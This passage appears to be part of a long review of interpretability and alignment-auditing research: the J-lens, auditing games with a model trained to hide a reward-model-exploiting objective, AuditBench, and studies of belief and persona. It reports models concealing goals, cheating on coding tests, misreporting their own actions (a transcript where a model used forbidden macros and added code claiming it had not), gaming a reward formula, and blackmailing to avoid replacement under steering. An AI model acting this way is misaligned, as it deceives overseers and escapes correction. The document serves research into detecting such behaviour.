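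They also point out large differences between the model and the brain. Brain activity can sustain itself through loops, whereas information passes through a transformer's layers in one direction for each token. The model can partly make up for this by writing tokens and reading them back. It also has no body and no lasting memory of past conversations.

In people, a faint image tends to enter consciousness either fully or not at all. Dehaene and Naccache suggested testing Claude for the same effect. Anthropic's team replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' vectors. In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From around the layer where the J-space begins, it switched sharply to one country or the other. This resembles the human effect, though the switch occurred in the activation as a whole, not just in the J-space.

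Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, philosophers and researchers who study AI consciousness, accept that Claude has some representations that are especially available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these form a unified stream, in which the same mechanisms control what enters and what happens to it afterward. A workspace in the traditional sense would also have to connect specialized modules, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found any.

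Part of their doubt concerns how the lens works. Gurnee and colleagues found that later parts of the model amplify J-lens vectors much more than other directions, and they interpret this as broadcasting. But the lens selects vectors that strongly affect the output, so we should expect many of them to have large effects inside the model too, possibly by many unrelated routes.

The same objection applies to some of the reporting results, but it can't explain all of them. In another experiment, inspired by a test psychologists use on people, Claude read a passage that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it. Claude then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from early J-space layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but it made Claude fail about five times as often when it had to avoid France. If the vector only made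 Claude more likely to say "France", removing it should have made this mistake rarer.

### Replications and the limits of single words

Nanda's team built a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from just 25 prompts. They reproduced several results, including some on hidden steps in translation, and found that swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported. Their poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda says could be due to mistakes in the replication or a weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so these tests didn't clearly show that the model used an intermediate step. Nanda is still convinced that models have some kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives imperfect access to it, but he takes no firm position on whether this memory is a global workspace.

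Barez and colleagues say one of the method's main limitations is that it can only show single tokens, so "prompt injection" can appear only as "prompt" and "injection". Some longer Chinese phrases are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, and Nanda's team found that phrases meaning "what does this mean" appeared when the model read ambiguous sentences. An English-language model might represent the same idea without having a single token for it.

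This also makes it hard to measure how much the J-space can hold. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, but several may stand for one idea, such as "dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", and other ideas may have no vector. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the lens at a time, counting all the layers together.

The lens also lists words without showing how they relate, which is a more serious problem for anyone trying to find out what a model believes. "Fake" was prominent both when Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that someone had fabricated to manipulate it and when Opus 4.6 was about to fabricate a software bug. A researcher can't tell from the word alone whether the model considers something fake or intends to fake it. Anthropic has also used the lens to look for planted goals and for signs that a model recognizes it is being tested,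 and the same ambiguity can arise there.

### Access and experience

Philosophers call information access-conscious when a system can use it for reasoning, report and the control of action. Phenomenal consciousness means felt experience, such as what it is like to be in pain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports experiments on access and states that they don't tell us whether Claude feels anything.

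Dehaene and Naccache doubt that there is a separate question about feeling. They expect the apparent mystery to disappear once scientists explain how the brain processes conscious information. Butlin and colleagues consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that mechanistic interpretability has produced, but think this evidence makes it only modestly more likely that the models have experiences. Theories such as global workspace theory try to explain why people are conscious of some things and not others, so they can leave out conditions that every human brain meets and a computer may not, such as being made of living cells.

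Claude's descriptions of its own experience don't settle whether it has any. When Gurnee and colleagues removed part of the J-space while Claude narrated its stream of consciousness, Claude kept writing fluently but used much less language about feelings and sensations. The same happened when it described someone opening a letter from a person they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space seems to help Claude write about experience in general.

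## Do the tools find a hidden objective that was deliberately trained in?

Researchers know in advance which hidden objective a model organism has, unlike with an ordinary model. They can therefore measure how often a tool finds the objective and how often it raises a false alarm on a similar model without that objective.

Researchers use this idea in auditing games, in which one group trains a model with a concealed flaw and others investigate it without knowing what the flaw is. The best-studied game uses the previously mentioned Claude variant with a hidden goal, which Marks and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

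### Building a model with a secret

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages in the training of the model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, it learned from text that included invented documents about a University of Oxford study, *Persistent Systematic Biases in RLHF Reward Models*. The fictional study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as a dislike of responses that tell users to see a doctor.

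In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. They held back the other five as a test. If the model acted on those five too, that would suggest it had learned to seek high scores and was applying what it had read, rather than repeating 47 separate habits.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, ran this test on a version they built from Llama 3.3 70B. Training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring responses made the model exploit the held-back biases more often too, but training only on high-scoring responses did not. Concealment also fits the objective, because one of the invented biases is an extremely low score for any response that admits to flaws in the model's training.

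### The blind audit

Anthropic asked four teams to investigate the original model without telling them its objective, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. Three teams could inspect the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts through the API that outside developers use, and it did not find the objective despite extensive efforts.

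Marks told VentureBeat that the model had learned to conceal the objective only when writing as the assistant. When researchers made it write the user's next message instead, he said, it would sometimes "totally spill the beans", though only 1.2% of these samples revealed information about the biases. Prompts that described the assistant in the third person elicited such information in 11.4% of samples. Researchers also found sparse autoencoder (SAE) features connected with the objective that were active even on innocuous questions.

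The audit shows that access matters, but it doesn't show that interpretability was necessary. The three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and anyone who found the Oxford documents would have had most of the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in earlier work on this game depended crucially on access to the training data.

### Replacing the auditors with agents

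AI agents can play the same auditing game many times, starting afresh each time, so researchers can use them to compare tools. People can play only once, because after that they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and look at its SAE features. In one run, a feature led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model.

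The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. They had used this game while developing the agent, so the figures may be too high.

Even a 42% detection rate provides limited reassurance. If the chance that a model had a dangerous goal were 10% and the combined agents found none, that chance would fall only to about 6%, by the same calculation as for the tool that finds half of all dangerous goals.

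The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the Oxford documents, but failed with one trained on data without those documents. This suggests that the first SAE may have worked as a complicated way of searching the training data for incriminating text.

### Audits with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on general text that did not include the documents. They gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 different combinations of tools and asked it to find the root cause of the model's behaviour. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original auditing game.

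Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports. To win, an agent had to show that the model knew its biases were a documented phenomenon. The agent could do this by naming the Oxford study, finding training text about the biases, or finding internal evidence that the model classed its own behaviour as exploiting them. Listing odd habits wasn't enough. The researchers added the third option because an earlier grader had scored reports with that kind of evidence too low. They graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's rules until its grades matched theirs, then left the rules unchanged.

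Agents could win using only an NLA and conversation with the model. A typical successful agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA throughout the response, and found descriptions of "known reward model biases". The SAE did not reliably help any group of agents. It had features for particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

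The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not those that could search only the pretraining text. Agents with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. They did better than agents with all the data, which tended to assume that the problem came from post-training and looked there first. A simple text search can evidently work better than an interpretability tool if the auditor knows where to look. The NLA helped agents explain the model's odd habits, but it didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

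The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA described activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier researchers had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on activations from the usual depth, about two-thirds of the way through the model, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have this guidance and might choose the wrong layer.

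### What the Jacobian lens picked up

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the same hidden-objective model and to a baseline without the objective. They looked at the J-lens's highest-ranked words just as each model began to respond. Some prompts touched on one of the biases, such as a request for a banana bread recipe. Others asked the model about itself or were unrelated, such as "What is 17 times 23?"

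"Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words for all three kinds of prompt, most often when a prompt related to a bias. Neither word appeared for the baseline on any prompt. The older logit lens found neither word in the hidden-objective model.

This is a clear difference between the two models, but the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out from more ordinary words such as "chat", "assistant" and "prompt".

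The second test used a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on coding tasks. They trained it first on documents describing particular cheats, then with reinforcement learning on coding problems. It learned to cheat on a large share of tasks and also misbehaved in ways nobody had directly trained. After later safety training, it behaved well in ordinary chats but still misbehaved as a coding agent.

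Gurnee and colleagues compared a clean baseline with versions of the model saved after each of the three stages. They gave all four versions 40 ordinary coding prompts and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" near the top of the lens's list. One prompt asked for a program to check credit card numbers. When they made the response begin with "I", the baseline's list included "code" and "request", while words like "fake", "fraud" and "hidden" dominated the other three lists. None of the versions showed this signal on prompts that weren't about coding.

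The signal was already substantial after training on the documents alone, before the model had practised cheating. Reinforcement learning strengthened it, and safety training weakened it without removing it. The documents may have given the model a deceptive disposition, as the researchers suggest. But the lens may also have been detecting a representation of the documents' subject, which any coding prompt could activate.

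### Do white-box tools beat simple questioning?

These tests concern only two planted traits. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such results hold more widely. The researchers built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and others from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

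An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. The most successful tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts and collect the responses, without using the investigated model's internals.

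| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text, with no chat format | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Model continues a response that has already been started for it | 51.6% |
| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped in some cases. On models with the weaker training against confession, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the model had learned from documents. If it had learned from conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. With the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly worse on both kinds of model.

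One behaviour was scepticism about regulating AI, which appeared only when a user discussed specific legislation. In one model trained on documents, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting alone, 8 of 16 with an SAE and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. Two of the prompt-writing tools each led to 15 successes.

Part of the problem was how the agent used the evidence. In a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers, the SAE found features for the format of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. A better agent might do more with the same tools. Separately, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. AuditBench also didn't include NLAs or the J-lens, so it can't show how they compare with the best prompting methods.

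### Are planted objectives unusually easy to find?

Researchers often create a model organism by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, suspected that this makes the trait artificially visible. They studied 33 model organisms and ran each one, along with the original model, on thousands of unrelated web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they computed the average change in the activations:

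δ = average of (activation after training − activation before training)

This difference often revealed the subject of the training. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When researchers added a multiple of δ to its activations and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about a method for baking cakes. An agent given such results and five queries identified the general subject in 91% of cases. Without such results, the best agent did so in 39%, even with 50 queries.

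The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. When the researchers replaced this component with its value from the original model, predictions of the training texts got worse, but predictions of ordinary text improved in two of the three models they tested.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces. When half of the data was unrelated text, none of the agents averaged above 2 out of 5, though some models also learned the false facts less well. Broad training, like that used to turn a model into an assistant, left few or no traces. Success on a narrowly trained model may therefore be weak evidence that the tools can find a trait that emerges from ordinary training.

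Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this more directly on small models with about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods to give each of 61 models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The success of activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the J-lens still varied greatly with the training method.

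In a more realistic method, the researchers altered some of the model's original post-training data instead of adding a separate training stage afterwards. This often made the quirk harder to find. Training a fresh model on transcripts from one that already had the quirk often hid it much more thoroughly. These were small models with harmless quirks, but the tools were similar to those researchers use on larger models.

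This objection applies less to the hidden-objective model than to many others, because the Oxford documents were only part of the text it learned from and it then went through two further kinds of training. But "reward" and "bias" appeared even when the model was multiplying 17 by 23. Minder and colleagues would expect a training artefact to produce a constant signal like this on unrelated prompts, although a model that always pursued high scores might produce it too.

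The tools can also help when training is less narrow. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) taught models secrets such as the user's gender. For two of the three types of secret, they used ten times as many unrelated examples as relevant ones, to avoid the traces that narrow training leaves. The logit lens and SAEs still helped an auditor guess the secrets, though writing the start of the model's response for it helped more. However, the auditor was told what kind of secret to look for, and for gender there were only two options.

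Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which most resembles a future model with a goal of its own. This would at least keep researchers from relying on a tool that works on only one kind of model organism. For now, failing a test is stronger evidence that a tool is weak than passing is that it is strong, because a tool that misses an objective with unusually clear traces will probably miss subtler ones too.

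### Are the tools just retrieving training text?

The NLA in the hidden-objective audit was never trained on the Oxford documents, which partly answers the worry that such tools just search the training data. But it began as a copy of the hidden-objective model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from those documents, and its descriptions sometimes even named the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the NLA bringing out the model's latent knowledge. That would still be useful to an auditor, who could start an NLA from any suspect model in the same way. But it isn't clear how much of the description came from the activation and how much was already in the NLA's weights.

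The Llama replication by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues provides cleaner evidence because it used an SAE trained on the ordinary Llama model, which had not been exposed to the documents. One feature was active when the hidden-objective model exploited several apparently unrelated biases, such as giving numbers needless decimal places, recommending films and encouraging people to vote. It was also active on the Oxford documents. This suggests that the model represented something the behaviours had in common, and that an SAE can find it without having been trained on the documents.

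An auditor might still not have understood the feature. In the original Llama model, it was mostly active on technical text, including chemistry and machine learning, so its usual label wouldn't have mentioned reward models. The researchers say they don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditing team. Such tools were needed more for this model because, after it learned to conceal its objective, making it write the user's messages or describe the assistant in the third person almost never revealed the objective.

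A model might also have no concept of an objective that emerged naturally, such as pleasing its graders. The NLA could describe "known reward model biases" partly because invented documents had taught the model that these biases existed and that researchers had catalogued them. But language models' training data includes a lot of text about AI systems that cheat for reward, and a model that learned to cheat might represent its behaviour in those terms.

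Anthropic has also tested its whole auditing process on models with planted behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent examined five models. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic, and the auditors identified all three without flagging either of the harmless models. But the three had not learned to hide their sabotage, so the test was easier than the hidden-objective game.

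## What would make an internal state a belief, and whose belief would it be?

To win the hidden-objective game, an agent had to show that the model *knew* its biases were a documented phenomenon, and the grader accepted a description of the model's activations as evidence. But a model can represent something without believing it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant. The imagined scene is false, but the person would be making a mistake only if they *believed* it.

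Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state a belief, and the answer affects which experiments could find one. It is also unclear whose belief it would be, because a language model can write as Claude, as a pirate or as the user, and each may believe different things.

### Four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false or gives it a level of confidence. They propose four conditions for calling such a state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

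The tag should be accurate about things the model had every chance to learn, such as the capital of France. Otherwise the model's beliefs couldn't help explain why it performs so well. A state that tracked how often people repeat a sentence would fail this condition, because it would mark popular myths as true. Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect accuracy on every subject. They compare their condition to a principle from the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, who held that we can't work out what someone believes unless we assume they are right about most simple things.

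Accuracy alone can't identify a belief, because researchers can measure accuracy only on statements whose truth is settled. For those statements, "true" coincides with other properties, such as "true and easy to check online".

To be coherent, the tags should be consistent, so a model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. They should also extend to combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". An early set of truth probes failed the consistency condition. They scored over 80% on common facts, but only 40–60% once Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to the test.

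Researchers can test coherence even when they don't know the answer to a question. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent model shouldn't be confident of both "even" and "odd". However, too many states satisfy this condition, since a state that tracked what is true in some imaginary world could be perfectly coherent.

A uniform tag can be read the same way whatever the subject. A model would fail this condition if it marked truth along one direction for cities and along an unrelated one for numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence that real models fail it. The best direction for reading truth can differ even between plain and negated statements about cities. They admit that the condition is partly for the researchers' benefit. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers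 couldn't read them on a new subject, where they would most like to.

Finally, the tag should affect what the model writes in the way a belief would. In the earlier example about singular and plural subjects, *b* was always right but the model did not use it, so *b* would fail this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a test in which a model advises someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model uses that state as a belief, it might then recommend the newspaper.

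It is harder to test whether a model uses a representation when the representation is a belief than when it is grammatical. A model that represents a subject as plural should write "are", but what it should do with a belief depends on its goals. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would write very different things.

Harding's conditions for representation already cover information and use, so Herrmann and Levinstein add coherence and uniformity. They leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. Within one conversation, we might expect a belief to last until the model learns something relevant.

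### Does a belief have to be something inside the model?

On many accounts of belief, we can attribute a belief to someone without finding an inner tag for it, as people did successfully long before anyone could scan a brain. A dispositional account says that to believe a bridge is safe is to be inclined to walk across it, to say "yes" when asked if it is safe, and to be surprised if it collapses. Decision theorists similarly infer beliefs from choices. If someone would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows, they think rain is more likely.

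Herrmann and Levinstein accept all this, but argue that language models put researchers in an unusual position. Bets reveal little about a model because it can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. The models they discussed could act only by producing text and didn't plan over long periods. But researchers can read and change any of a model's activations.

The argument from limited behaviour is weaker than it was in 2024, because models now work as agents on long tasks. If an agent believes that a file is only test code, that belief should affect how it edits the file, what it checks afterwards and what it tells a colleague. A researcher could look for this pattern without examining the model's internals. The argument from access still holds, and it matters most when a model might be hiding what it believes.

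The two kinds of account can disagree about the same model. Suppose a model has a clear internal tag that marks a drug as dangerous. The model relies on the tag when someone asks about the drug directly, but recommends the drug when writing a treatment plan. Someone who identifies the belief with the tag could say that the model believes the drug is dangerous and sometimes fails to act on that belief. A dispositionalist would say that the model only partly believes it, and that finding the tag doesn't change this.

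Hofweber and colleagues measure how strongly a model believes something from its output probabilities. They ask "Is it the case that p?" and compare the total probability of all the ways of agreeing with that of all the ways of disagreeing:

credence in p = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

If a model asked about a claim gives 70% to various forms of "yes", 10% to forms of "no" and 20% to evasive replies, its credence in the claim is 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. Its credence in the opposite claim should be 0.125. If that credence is 0.3 instead, the two add up to more than one, so the model's credences are incoherent. The method needs no probe and works for any claim that can be put as a question. But it measures only what the model reveals in its answers, and Hofweber and colleagues say it won't work for a model that has learned to lie.

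They also ask whether a model is at fault for being incoherent. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster can be neither rational nor irrational. They argue that a model with only pretraining is like the toaster. Its job is to predict text, and the text it learned from is full of contradictions. Even if it builds an internal model of the world, that world model can be false and still do what it is supposed to do, as long as it predicts the text well. A belief is supposed to be true, so on this view none of the pretrained model's states are beliefs.

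Post-training can change this. If developers reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly for helping to produce true answers, and those states can become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a model to a camera, or training it on text chosen for being true, could have the same effect. They acknowledge the objection that human raters can reward only what they think is true.

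The argument about pretraining has a more basic problem. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, evolution selected people for reproducing, and people still came to track the truth because it helped. If the target of a training process determined the function of the states it produces, the function of human beliefs would be reproduction, and a delusion that helped people reproduce would not be a mistake. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that evolution gave some of our states the function of being true because true states helped us survive. But then pretraining could give some of a model's states the same function, because true states help it predict text. So it is doubtful that beliefs begin only with post-training, though post-training could well make a model's states more truthful.

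### From active concepts to whole claims

Philosophers call beliefs, hopes and fears propositional attitudes because each is an attitude towards a whole claim, such as "even numbers earn a reward". Most interpretability tools, including the J-lens, show only which concepts are active. If a tool lists "reward", "even" and "odd", the model may represent that even numbers earn a reward, that odd ones do, or that someone is wondering which.

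In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system, which would take the facts about a model's computation and produce a running list of the model's attitudes, such as what it believes and wants. A better version would also record the model's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism responsible for it. Chalmers is open to including attitudes beyond the familiar ones. He notes that even for people we have only piecemeal logs, based mostly on behaviour.

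The system might also need facts about the model's surroundings. Two agents could have the same activations when representing "this file is test code", but each would be right or wrong about a different file.

NLA descriptions look like entries in such a log because they are whole sentences. To rely on one, researchers would have to check both that the model represents the claim and what attitude it takes toward it. A model that has just read "even numbers earn a reward" might represent that sentence without accepting it.

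### Changing a reward into a penalty

Anthropic ran an experiment that comes close to such a check. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, its researchers found a training transcript in which they had told the model not to use macros. The model used one anyway and added a line of code stating that it hadn't. According to the NLA, the model was thinking about how to mislead its grader, though it didn't write this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then studied a simpler case of unspoken reasoning about grading in Claude Opus 4.6.

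A user asked Claude for a random odd number between 0 and 100. The system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message, contained a formula that gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers and nothing for odd ones. Claude always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it Claude almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the reward for even numbers and described Claude as suspecting a test and still weighing both kinds of answer.

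The researchers chose the last character of the tag that closed the formula, where the information about the reward was strong. They took five descriptions of the activation there and changed "reward" to "penalty" throughout. They made a steering vector from these edits, as in the rhyme experiment, and added it at that one position. Claude gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. Claude still always answered with a number, so the change hadn't simply confused it.

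This is better evidence than the change from "rabbit" to "mouse", because the edit was about rewards and the effect was on numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured Claude's "latent belief about the situation". The table compares this conclusion with the four conditions.

| Condition | Evidence from the experiment | A further test |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The edit changed Claude's answers in the predicted direction | Ask for any number, odd or even, and see whether Claude avoids even ones |
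| Accuracy | The descriptions matched the formula in this prompt | Try many different formulas |
| Coherence | None | Ask the edited model whether 41 or 42 would earn more |
| Uniformity | None | Use the same vector where the reward is for something else, such as short answers |

The test for use in the table is needed because Claude gives odd numbers anyway when there is no formula. An edit that only weakened the information about the reward would therefore have the same effect as one that turned the reward into a penalty. The random vector rules out general damage, but not this weakening. Letting Claude choose any number would help distinguish the two explanations. It should choose even numbers about as often as it does without the formula if the information is only weaker, and less often if it takes even numbers to be penalized.

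The experiment also doesn't show whether Claude believes the formula. At the end of the tag, Claude has just read the formula, so the activation may represent only what the prompt contains. Researchers could test this by adding a sentence saying that the formula is out of date. Claude's representation of the formula might stay the same, but any belief that even numbers earn a reward should weaken.

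A dispositionalist would worry more about how fragile the behaviour was. Small changes to the prompt, and even tiny numerical differences in how the software ran the model, could change whether Claude gave odd or even numbers. The result appeared not to replicate on Anthropic's public API. One of these changes, raising the reward, made even answers more common, which makes sense if Claude was acting on a belief about the reward. But there is less reason to call a state a belief if it hardly ever affects what a model does outside one particular setup.

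### The same directions for every character

Even if further tests showed that a state met all four conditions, it might be the belief of a character the model is writing. To write dialogue for a flat-earther, a model has to represent what the flat-earther thinks and use it consistently to generate what comes next.

Some of the best evidence on whether a model keeps its characters' states apart from its own comes from research on emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed components that were prominent in neutral text.

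The resulting directions tracked more than emotional words. When a user reported taking Tylenol and feeling great, the direction for "terrified" was more active at a dose of 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000. In the middle and later layers, the directions tended to reflect whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words, regardless of whose emotion it was.

To find out whether the Assistant, the character that answers the user, has emotion directions of its own, the researchers wrote conversations in which the user and the Assistant felt different things. The directions for the user's emotion while the user was speaking and the Assistant's emotion while the Assistant was speaking were very similar. A second set of directions, almost at right angles to the first, represented the emotion of whoever wasn't speaking. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced the user and the Assistant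 with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model evidently distinguishes the current speaker from the other participant, but the researchers found no directions reserved for the Assistant.

These directions strongly affected what the Assistant did. In one test, the model played a company's AI assistant that was about to be replaced and had discovered that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final one too often recognized such scenarios as tests. They steered the model by adding a vector 5% as long as a typical activation (a strength of 0.05).

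| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when strongly steered away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when strongly steered towards it. In one example, the steered model cheated without any sign of desperation in what it wrote.

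The researchers also searched for a signal of a character's emotion that stays present even when the emotion has no bearing on the current sentence. They trained a classifier to choose among 15 emotions. It was right 76% of the time when a character was hiding the emotion and 39% of the time when the character was discussing a neutral topic. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time. But on ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training examples. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model may instead look up a character's emotion from earlier in the text when it becomes relevant.

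People still believe that Paris is in France while they are asleep. A model's belief could likewise consist in its ability to retrieve the information when needed, in which case a tool that reads one activation could easily miss it.

### Personas that change behaviour

OpenAI found in 2025 that narrow training can change which character a model plays. Other researchers had shown that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's researchers used sparse autoencoders to compare a model before and after such training. They found several features for misaligned personas, the most influential of which was a "toxic persona" feature associated with morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Steering with this feature could make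 an ordinary model misaligned, while steering against it improved a misaligned model's behaviour. Training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour.

This supports the idea that a model draws on characters learned in pretraining, and that post-training makes one of them the default. It doesn't show what those characters believe. A persona feature could change the model's goals or tone without changing its view of the facts. If the misaligned model gives bad medical advice, for example, it may represent the advice as correct, or it may represent it as harmful and give it anyway.

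### The Assistant's point of view

The J-lens provides evidence that post-training gives the Assistant a special position. Gurnee and colleagues compared a post-trained Claude model with the pretrained model it came from, and found that the post-trained model often reacted as the Assistant while still processing the user's message.

They used the Tylenol example again and read the lens partway through the user's sentence "all my pain is gone". The post-trained model's list included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the dangerous dose, and "safe" for the normal dose. The pretrained model's list was "pain", "now" and "feels" whatever the dose. In nine prompts where a user mentioned a death while asking about something practical, words such as "sorry" and "grief" were also more prominent in the post-trained model than in the pretrained one during the user's message. Both models expressed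 sympathy in their replies.

The researchers ran three further experiments to look for signs that the model monitors the Assistant's behaviour. In the first, they asked the model to play 40 characters, such as a cynic or a demon. Just before its reply, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the lens. These words didn't rank high when the model was answering as Claude, and they never did in the pretrained model. The same words appeared when the researchers supplied long conversations in which the Assistant had gradually drifted out of character.

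In the second experiment, the model chose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. The researchers then wrote the start of its reply, selecting the option it preferred less. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. It was much weaker when they selected the option the model preferred, or when they made the model state a wrong capital city.

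The model did not state this objection, and in 88% of cases it went on to argue for the option it had originally rejected. But when the researchers made it begin with a factual error or an obviously wrong account of someone else's preference, it argued for the mistake only 3% of the time. So the model's own preference shows up in the lens but not in what the model does next, and a dispositionalist could reasonably ask how firmly the model holds it.

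The third experiment reused the instruction to copy an unrelated sentence without thinking about a given concept. The forbidden concept appeared in the lens for both models. "Damn" appeared in 82% of trials with the post-trained model and 30% with the pretrained one, and words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% and 17%, respectively. None of these words appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model registering its failure, but they acknowledge that the words might be a response to the instruction itself, whether or not the model failed.

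### Is it the character's belief or the model's?

The argument that any belief belongs to a character starts from pretraining. To predict what people in a document will write, a model has to represent what they feel and think. Post-training then teaches it to write for one more character, the Assistant. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the emotion study, says that modern training pushes models to act like a character with human-like characteristics. The model uses the same emotion directions for the Assistant as for everyone else, and a modest amount of training can replace the Assistant with a nastier character. On this view, "Claude believes the file is test code" is like "Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer". The statement can be true, and useful for predicting the next scene, even if the author doesn't believe it.

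One reply is that this character's actions have real effects. Sofroniew and colleagues say it would be wrong to dismiss the emotion directions as "just" character simulation, because the model does its work by playing the Assistant. If the Assistant deletes a file because it believes the file is test code, the file is gone whether the belief belonged to the character or the model. This is a good reason for developers to study the Assistant's states, but it doesn't settle whether the model has a separate view of its own.

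The shared directions are also weaker evidence than they look. Everyone uses the word "I" to refer to themselves. A model could likewise have one direction for the current speaker's fear and use it for the Assistant at one moment and the user at the next. The important evidence would be how the model connects the fear to a particular speaker and what it does as a result. People presumably also use some of the same concepts to think about their own fear and other people's.

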